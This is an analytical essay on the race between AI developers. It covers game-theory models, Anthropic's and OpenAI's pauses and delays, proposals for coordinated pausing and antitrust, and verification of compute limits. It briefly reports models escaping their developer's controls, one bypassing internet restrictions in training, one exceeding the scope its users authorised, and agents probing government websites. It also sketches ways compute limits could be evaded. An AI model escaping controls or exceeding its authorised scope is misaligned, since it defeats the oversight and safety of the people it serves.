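Suppose there are two teams, everyone knows their capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader can then be safer than the follower by up to Δ and still win. The follower keeps cutting its own safety for as long as it would rather win at that level than let the safer leader win. It stops cutting when

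s = (1 − e)(s + Δ).

Solving for the follower's s and adding Δ gives the leader's safety:

Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

A team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 therefore builds AI that has a 30% chance of going well. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the chance to 60%, and doubling the lead would do the same. Adding teams lowers the chance because it narrows the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the leader is ahead on average by a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

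The teams also take greater risks when they know more about one another. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the AI has a 50% chance of going well if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance falls to 33%, because a leader that knows its lead is tiny takes almost no safety precautions.

This is a reason for some caution about openness between rivals. OpenAI published the history of its perplexity scores in November, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wants shared measures so that companies can pace themselves. But such measures also show a company how close its rivals are, which in the model makes everyone less careful. The model leaves out agreements, though, and rivals can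 hardly agree to limit something they can't measure.

### Is AI really an arms race?

Grace thinks people assume too quickly that AI is an arms race. She starts with a simple arms race between two players. A player loses 1 by building a weapon but takes 10 from the other if the other doesn't build one, so each does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if either builds, both lose everything. In that case neither has a reason to build, even if the other does.

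Between these extremes, she gives building a 50% chance of destroying everything. A player who builds alone can then expect to lose 1, so neither player should build if the other doesn't. But if the other player builds, a player can expect to lose 6 by building too and 10 by not building. Each player should therefore copy the other, as in the two-developer game with a 60% risk.

Grace's argument is strongest for people who think that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. They can't gain by building it first, so having a rival gives them no reason to hurry. If everyone shared their view, no treaty would be necessary. Grace points out that people all over the world avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them. But most developers don't think catastrophe is close to certain, and the ones who worry least are the hardest to persuade.

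In a more complicated model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and capability, and assumes that half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, the rival puts everything into capability, and unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The careful side would have a 50% chance of winning if it ignored safety and no chance if it worked only on safety. Grace finds that it should work only on safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the chance of winning.

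The two-developer game gives the opposite answer, mainly because losing is so much worse in it. Suppose the risk is 60%, but a developer that slows down can share safety research that cuts it to 30%. If losing pays 40 instead of 10, slowing down is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, compared with 20 for racing. If losing pays 10, even research that removed all risk couldn't make slowing down worth more than 10. Someone who mainly wants AI to go well for humanity might see losing to a careful rival as a good result, though shareholders would probably see it as a bad one. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but they show that the case for racing depends on what the racers want.

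Real developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward each other's restraint. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits do, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

There is some evidence that setting an example works. OpenAI, for instance, matched Anthropic's commitment to let in embedded evaluators. But according to thezvi, the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and awkward. thezvi also says that a company that stays at the front to set an example encourages the others to race. Rivals are more likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice than to halt training.

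Reciprocity might also fail when it matters most, because a developer that expects to win the race for good within a few months has little to fear from later retaliation by rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post trusted Amodei not to announce a fake pause, except in the last few months before superintelligence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to hold back if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger protection against misuse and theft as models became more capable. The policy was voluntary, and other companies published similar ones.

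Anthropic removed its promise to pause alone from the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a team with high enmity would behave this way, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows. But this condition also made the remaining promise least useful in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

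Anthropic had changed its safety commitments before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without meeting a 2023 promise to define the fourth level first. Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. It later added that its policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, although the policy no longer included the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. A company can have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote before it understood the problem. But a rival deciding whether to slow down has little assurance that a promise will last if the company that made it can rewrite it.

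### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models had escaped its controls. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the first pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes the first pause as partial. The company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days after that run started, OpenAI began to release its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so the pause didn't keep the model off the market for long.

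The second pause came in September, after a model got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. But OpenAI's report, as described in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September, as does Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

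OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, which doesn't involve tools, though many headlines described the pause as a halt to all training of those models. The company set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

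OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Shelving the release didn't by itself slow OpenAI's research. By early December, roughly two months later, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market, and thezvi's *AI #197* was calling it the latest frontier model.

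OpenAI's record shows that competition doesn't prevent every pause. A company that can't control its systems has its own reasons to stop, because another escape could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or action by regulators. In the game, such an escape raises the company's estimate of the risk and lowers the value of winning. But these incentives are stronger for dangers that have already appeared than for a danger that a company would have to prevent the first time.

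### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

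Anthropic appears to have announced one delay twice, though some accounts could give the impression of two separate pauses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported in October that the company had stopped training for more than a month, but the prospectus it was reporting on announced a decision to delay the pretraining of a new base model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software engineer, reasonably treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. The emphasis did change, as the prospectus mentions only protection against theft, while Amodei also gives alignment as a reason.

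Much of Anthropic's other work continued. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. UA.News reports that smaller research projects also continued, and that Amodei admits they will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time. Meanwhile, the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and started moving more than 100 other employees. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers.

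Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. A developer that stopped all progress for that long would have a time horizon of about 12.6 hours when it would otherwise have reached 16 hours.

But Anthropic didn't stop all progress, so the real effect is smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which built the model behind this estimate, and he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. He expects the wait to achieve more if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over research, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

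The estimate of two or three days comes only from a forecasting model, but its direction is plausible because researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods and then start pretraining with better ones. If Lifland is roughly right, the delay is useful mainly for the safety and security work that Anthropic does during it. Moving more than 100 people to that work could matter far more than the change in the schedule.

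Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did change its schedule in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. So the delay probably happened, but how much the company gave up is less clear.

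Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a finished product for four months may well put a company at a greater commercial disadvantage than starting a training run six weeks late, although it does less to slow AI development.

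### How large is the lead?

A lead matters because it limits how long a developer can slow down before someone overtakes it. If a developer is L months ahead and works at a fraction r of its rival's pace, it loses its lead after

L / (1 − r)

months. With a three-month lead and half the rival's pace, that takes six months. The developer makes three months' worth of progress in that time, so it has delayed itself by three months. A different pace would change how quickly it used up the lead, but the total delay would be three months in every case.

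Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, two six-week delays by the leader would let the next company catch up. He also says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. MIRI puts that lead at about six months.

These leads are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. He estimates the US lead over China at a year at most, and MIRI estimates it at half a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any US lead, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary.

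In an early 2025 interview described in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei proposed using export controls to keep the US two years ahead of China and spending part of that time on safety. If the two countries were level, he warned, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. By his own figures, the US lead is now a quarter to a half of the two years he wanted.

All of these estimates are rough. A comparison of released models misses the ones that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It also isn't clear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up, while one of StanislavKrym's commenters thinks China has started to fall behind because US companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Amodei has reasons to emphasise a short lead, since it strengthens his case for export controls and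 makes a six-week delay look more generous. He also has better information than most people who might correct him.

Catching up may be easier than taking the lead. A follower can copy published methods, train on a leader's outputs or steal its weights, but it can't learn from these shortcuts how to build something better than the leader has. If Chinese developers rely heavily on them, they would slow down once they caught up, and perhaps sooner if the US companies slowed down first. For this reason, thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would push the frontier very far.

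This might make a national slowdown safer than the simple formula implies, but it does much less to protect a US company that slows down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic can both advance the frontier without copying each other, so if one slowed down, the other would probably pull ahead long before a Chinese developer caught up.

### What slowing down costs a company

Companies have to pay for their computing power whether or not they use it for training. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to thezvi's review of its prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of money, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and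 let competitors get ahead.

Anthropic could withstand the direct financial loss from starting its next model six weeks late. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the delay eventually cost it a tenth of six weeks' revenue, it would lose about $0.8 billion, compared with the $131 billion it has on hand. The greater danger is that customers move to a better model from OpenAI and stay there. Anthropic's growth had already slowed in the third quarter, when rivals' models were strong.

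According to thezvi, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement in its prospectus as central to its business plan, and says it will lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone, beyond letting in embedded evaluators. The later announcements of a six-week delay and a 14-day wait suggest that it will do a little more. But the company has now told its shareholders that it needs the process that Amodei wants the law to slow down. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

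### Do calls to slow down serve the leaders?

Some critics think Anthropic talks about danger to get rules that hurt its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a leading company in it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge is easy to believe because complying with complicated rules is easier for a company with billions of dollars and a large legal team.

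The timing of Amodei's second essay made some people more suspicious. He published it 11 days after Anthropic joined the stock market, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. However, the provider of a widely used share index was adding Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, which forced funds to buy the shares. The jump therefore doesn't establish that investors expect to profit from a slowdown, though it does suggest that they weren't very worried about one. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* suggests that some customers were worried.

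The contents of Amodei's proposal are better evidence than the share price. A company trying to protect itself would probably want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from liability. He would also exempt companies well behind the frontier. His waiting period would be hardest on the companies whose new models speed up research the most, which probably include his own.

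Anthropic's lobbying may not match its chief executive's essays. UA.News reports that someone leaked a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's top lobbyists then publicly promised to revise the draft, including its provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws. Even a well-meant law could protect the leading developers as a group from newcomers, because a newcomer would face the full cost of testing and audits just as it reached the frontier, before it had the revenue to pay for them.

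The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that regulatory capture works this way. He thinks it usually takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. He may be right about the present debate, but an agency would later have to set the law's thresholds and decide which models counted as much more capable. Fewer people would be watching by then, and the agency would depend on the companies for much of its information.

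Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely believe what they say about the risks. Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere but thinks this makes matters worse. He thinks a company that warns about the danger and builds the technology anyway makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

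When a company asks for a slowdown but keeps racing, it is hard to tell whether the company is sincere. In the two-developer game with a 20% risk, a developer that sincerely wanted both sides to slow down would still race until something forced its rival to slow down too, and so would a cynical developer that only wanted to look responsible. Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence of sincerity, so it matters how much Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos and delaying its next model.

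A selfish motive wouldn't make the proposal bad, either. Each developer in that game expects a payoff of 47.5 if both slow down and 40 if both race, so even a purely selfish one would want a rule that bound them both. The public should worry more about a rule that exempted only the company that helped write it.

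## What an agreement to slow down requires

A developer willing to slow down if its rivals do needs some way to know that they have. Companies could try to verify this themselves, with shared tests and outside auditors. A worldwide slowdown would also need the United States and China to check on each other, which is much harder.

### A shared pause after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 what frontier developers could do when one of them discovers that a model has dangerous capabilities. Their scheme has five steps:

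1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and deployment of similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safety measures.
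5. Developers resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict customers' access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research so that others can't quickly reproduce the capability. Developers can't withdraw a model once people can download its weights, so participants would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models. Alaga and Schuett are less sure that developers should stop doing the related research altogether.

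One large advantage of this kind of agreement over a general pause is that two developers can sign it without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. The one who thinks the danger is remote expects that no model will fail and that signing will barely restrict its work. This makes the definition of failure very important, but Alaga and Schuett leave it open, along with which models count as "similar". They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but experts who agree on that could still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

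These definitions determine how widely the scheme would have applied after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If "similar" means any model that can find and exploit security flaws as well as OpenAI's could, every leading developer should have paused and restricted products that people were already using. If it means only models closely related to the two involved, the scheme would have required little of anyone but OpenAI.

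OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Alaga and Schuett count such disclosure as one way of notifying other developers. It also paused some of its own training that summer and again in September. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Developers have therefore carried out the first two steps in some form, but the third, where one company's failed test makes its rivals stop too, is still only a proposal.

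Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could agree with one another to pause. A single auditor could test several companies' models, with each company agreeing to pause if any of the models failed. Or the law could require all developers to test and pause.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three carmakers agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would have to wait for better cars while the companies saved money on development, and a court would probably treat them as a cartel. AI developers who agreed to delay their next models would likewise make their customers wait for better ones.

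Good motives may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court answered that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

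A company that slows down alone doesn't break antitrust law, even if it hopes that others will follow, and neither do companies that all obey the same statute. The legal risk is greatest when developers agree among themselves to slow down. Alaga and Schuett think a third party could avoid some of the problem, since an auditor could tell the other companies about a failed test without the rivals talking to each other. But a court might still see a cartel if the rivals had first agreed to stop whenever the auditor told them to.

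Shared safety standards are probably easier to defend than a shared speed limit, because a company can still get ahead of its rivals by meeting a standard sooner. Amodei hopes the leading labs will agree both on shared standards and on how fast AI may advance unchecked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He wants the US government to give them antitrust waivers so that they can.

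Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety standards but didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is right about most safety work, because a company can monitor its models, give evaluators access and delay its own training runs without anyone's permission. But these steps don't restrain a rival that takes none of them, and OpenAI has since called for common industry standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

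Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the waivers. He thinks the rules for such an important technology shouldn't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, but his worry is reasonable. A group that may lawfully discuss how fast to improve its products could easily start to discuss prices too. A narrower waiver might cover only listed safety measures, require a regulator to attend the meetings and approve the results, and expire after a year or two. Congress could also remove the need for a waiver by imposing the same waiting period on every frontier developer, as Amodei now proposes.

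### Evaluators inside the companies

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he promised them "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, including offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's, according to UA.News. But until a law protects embedded evaluators, an AI company can send them away if it dislikes their findings, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies made firm and public commitments.

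It is only partly clear whether the evaluators have started work. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest public example of what Amodei described, but METR's staff started a month before he made his promise and left after 11 weeks, so they did not have the ongoing access he promised. It isn't clear that anyone has begun similar work at OpenAI. The labs have also withheld some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property, as thezvi complained.

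Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle to an agreement than they were to METR's assessment, which was heavily redacted. An evaluator checking compliance can answer a much narrower question than METR did, such as whether the company used its newest model for capabilities research in the 14 days after training. A rival would learn almost nothing useful from a yes or no answer.

To give that answer, the evaluator would need records of who used the model and for what. Someone could still mislead them by using a nearly finished version of the model before the 14 days began, or by describing capabilities research as safety research. Evaluators who worked in the company's offices would have a good chance of hearing about this from staff, an advantage over auditors who see only documents. If the same organisation worked inside every leading company, it could also apply the same standard to all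 of them, much like the single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

### Amodei's four levels of international agreement

Even perfect coordination among American companies would not bind developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the verified pause Anthropic has discussed would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, so both the United States and China would have to take part.

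Amodei describes four levels of agreement between governments, which the Los Angeles Times lists from the most feasible to the hardest:

1. Governments ban certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
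4. They agree to "full pacing" or even a pause, which substantially limits the overall rate of AI development.

The first level requires governments to give up very little, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Each can also check part of the other's compliance without permission, by testing whether the other country's public models give dangerous help. This check would miss a secret military programme, as would most others.

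Testing before release is harder because inspectors need to see models that companies consider secret. Like a delayed release, it protects people from product misuse but does little to slow research inside the labs. Governments would also probably exempt military models.

Amodei thinks the third level could still appeal to rivals. He writes that slowing recursive self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and might make everyone much safer. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

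The comparison is useful, but it makes the proposal look more workable than it is, for two reasons. First, compliance would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but can't observe the pace of research. Second, cheating could bring a much larger advantage. A country that hid ten extra missiles gained almost nothing, because the other side could still retaliate. If the feedback loop is as strong as Amodei fears, a country that secretly let AI improve itself at full speed for several months might gain a decisive lead, so the danger that justifies a speed limit also gives countries a reason to break it.

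Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, thinks the necessary cooperation is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current world. She suggests governments should instead make AI companies more responsible for the risks they create, and limit their access to electricity, water and other resources that data centres need. A government could do these things at home without a treaty, but it would be slowing down alone.

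### Finding the chips and checking their use

The MIRI team has the most concrete plan for verifying the fourth level. Its proposed agreement caps training compute, so inspectors mainly need to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are running. This is feasible because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier developers need thousands of them.

**Locating existing chips.** Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search sales records, require owners to report their chips, monitor electricity use, inspect suspicious sites at short notice and listen to whistleblowers. These methods are best at finding large data centres. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 200,000 of them would use about 280 megawatts, as much as a small city. That would be very hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company.

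A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts, which would not be unusual for an ordinary factory. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, the cluster could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and the authorities found 99% of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough for 200 such clusters. But a training run a hundred times larger than the limit would take one of these clusters over three years, so the search doesn't have to be perfect to prevent the largest runs.

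**Tracking new chips.** Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its owner. They would miss chips from any factory they didn't know about or couldn't enter. Tracking would also become harder as more countries learned to make their own chips. The MIRI team warns that supply chain bottlenecks will probably ease over time, which is one of its reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

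Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. A single group of 16 would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If 100 owners of such groups connected them over the internet, their 1,600 chips would reach it in about a week with perfect efficiency. Long-distance connections are slow, so they might achieve only a tenth of that speed, but they would still finish in about ten weeks. The rule therefore has to treat chips that work together as one group, even if they are in different buildings, and inspectors would have to look for the connections as well as the chips.

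**Telling training from inference.** The MIRI team wants to let people continue inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do much of the checking, which would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections.

Pretraining is usually easy to recognise because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to a shared set of parameters, whereas a chip that answers questions needs to communicate with only a few others. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, or rerun a sample of the recorded work to check that the results match.

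Reinforcement learning is much harder to recognise because the model spends a lot of its time attempting tasks, and a model attempting a programming task in training looks the same as one doing it for a customer. A developer could run this part of the training on chips registered for inference, then move the results elsewhere for the comparatively small job of updating the parameters.

Amodei's third level has a more basic problem. A finished model that does AI research is only running inference, so inspectors could correctly confirm that nobody was training anything while thousands of automated researchers designed the next model. To check a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, inspectors would have to look at what the models were working on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. The MIRI agreement would prohibit the research itself, so it also needs ways of checking what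 researchers do.

### How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat

A stricter agreement gives inspectors less time to discover that someone is breaking it. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead, and both countries promise to work at half their normal pace. If the follower secretly continues at full speed, it catches up after 12 months. If both had promised to stop completely, it would catch up after six.

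Now suppose there are five ways of discovering a secret project, such as electricity records and whistleblowers, and each has a 30% chance of doing so in any given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The chance of detection within six months is only about 59%. The real chances are unknown, and the methods aren't fully independent, since a project deep inside a military base might escape all five. But the calculation shows why the MIRI team relies on many imperfect methods at once. It also shows that a longer lead makes an agreement safer for the leader. If the leader were 12 months ahead, inspectors would have two years to catch a follower who broke a promise to work at half pace.

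Catching a violator is useful only if there is a penalty. The MIRI team would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council and respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. This might work against a small country. Neither superpower could easily impose it on the other, so the realistic penalty if one cheats is that the other resumes development too. That penalty is serious only if the cheating is found early, because it would hardly affect a country that had already won the race.

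### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No government has endorsed an agreement like MIRI's, and President Trump has rejected much weaker ones. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI was almost entirely good but needed careful handling, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation to control or stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but because it is voluntary, it gives little reassurance to a company that doubts its rivals' promises.

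China and the United States are at least talking about AI. In September, teams led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a first dialogue on the subject, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Then, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

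The United States and China don't quite agree on what they are discussing. The White House called their talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, and claimed that both leaders had accepted the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own announcement, which appears beside the American text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Anyone drafting a treaty to limit superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, would have to account for the US government's use of the word for ordinary chatbots.

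UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That is close to Amodei's second level, except that sharing methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for talks on pacing itself.

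Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. The Shenzhen agreement looks more like a shared statement of principle than an arms control agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's foreign ministry didn't mention specific limits on military systems in its account of the meeting.

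China's official position is friendlier to cooperation than Trump's, but it isn't a call to slow down. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump their countries should cooperate to reduce the security risks of AI and keep it "under human control". A government could say this while supporting any or none of Amodei's four levels.

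Chinese advisers have been more specific, although they don't speak for the government. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong in early December where several of them opposed the American calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agrees with Amodei that recursive self-improvement has already begun, but doesn't conclude that developers should slow down. On this evidence, China might accept common tests and incident reports much sooner than a limit on the pace of development.

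### Chip controls and Congress

The United States is trying to slow China down without its consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures.

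Anthropic thinks stronger controls on chips and on distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would also help them engage with Chinese experts on safety. A longer lead would give inspectors more time to detect cheating. But China has less reason to sign an agreement that would keep it one or two years behind, and it may see an American offer to slow down together as another way to hold it back.

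Export controls could also make verification harder in the long run. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind, but if it catches up, a growing share of the world's AI chips will come from factories whose records American inspectors have never seen.

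Congress may soon require better records of American chips. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export restrictions, including one to track Nvidia's AI chips more closely after they are sold abroad. Lawmakers are negotiating whether to include the bills in defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026. The bills are meant to keep chips away from China, but the tracking would produce some of the records an international agreement would need.

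The Business Times also says that large Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely. Such a law could make American companies slow down together without breaching antitrust rules, but Trump could veto it, and it would not bind developers in China.

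## Proposals to restrict teaching and publishing about AGI

A cap on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve, so Scher and colleagues at MIRI would restrict research as well as chips, although they call research restrictions "normally a bad idea". At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency they cite, a training run that needs 16 H100 chips today would need only one in about two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

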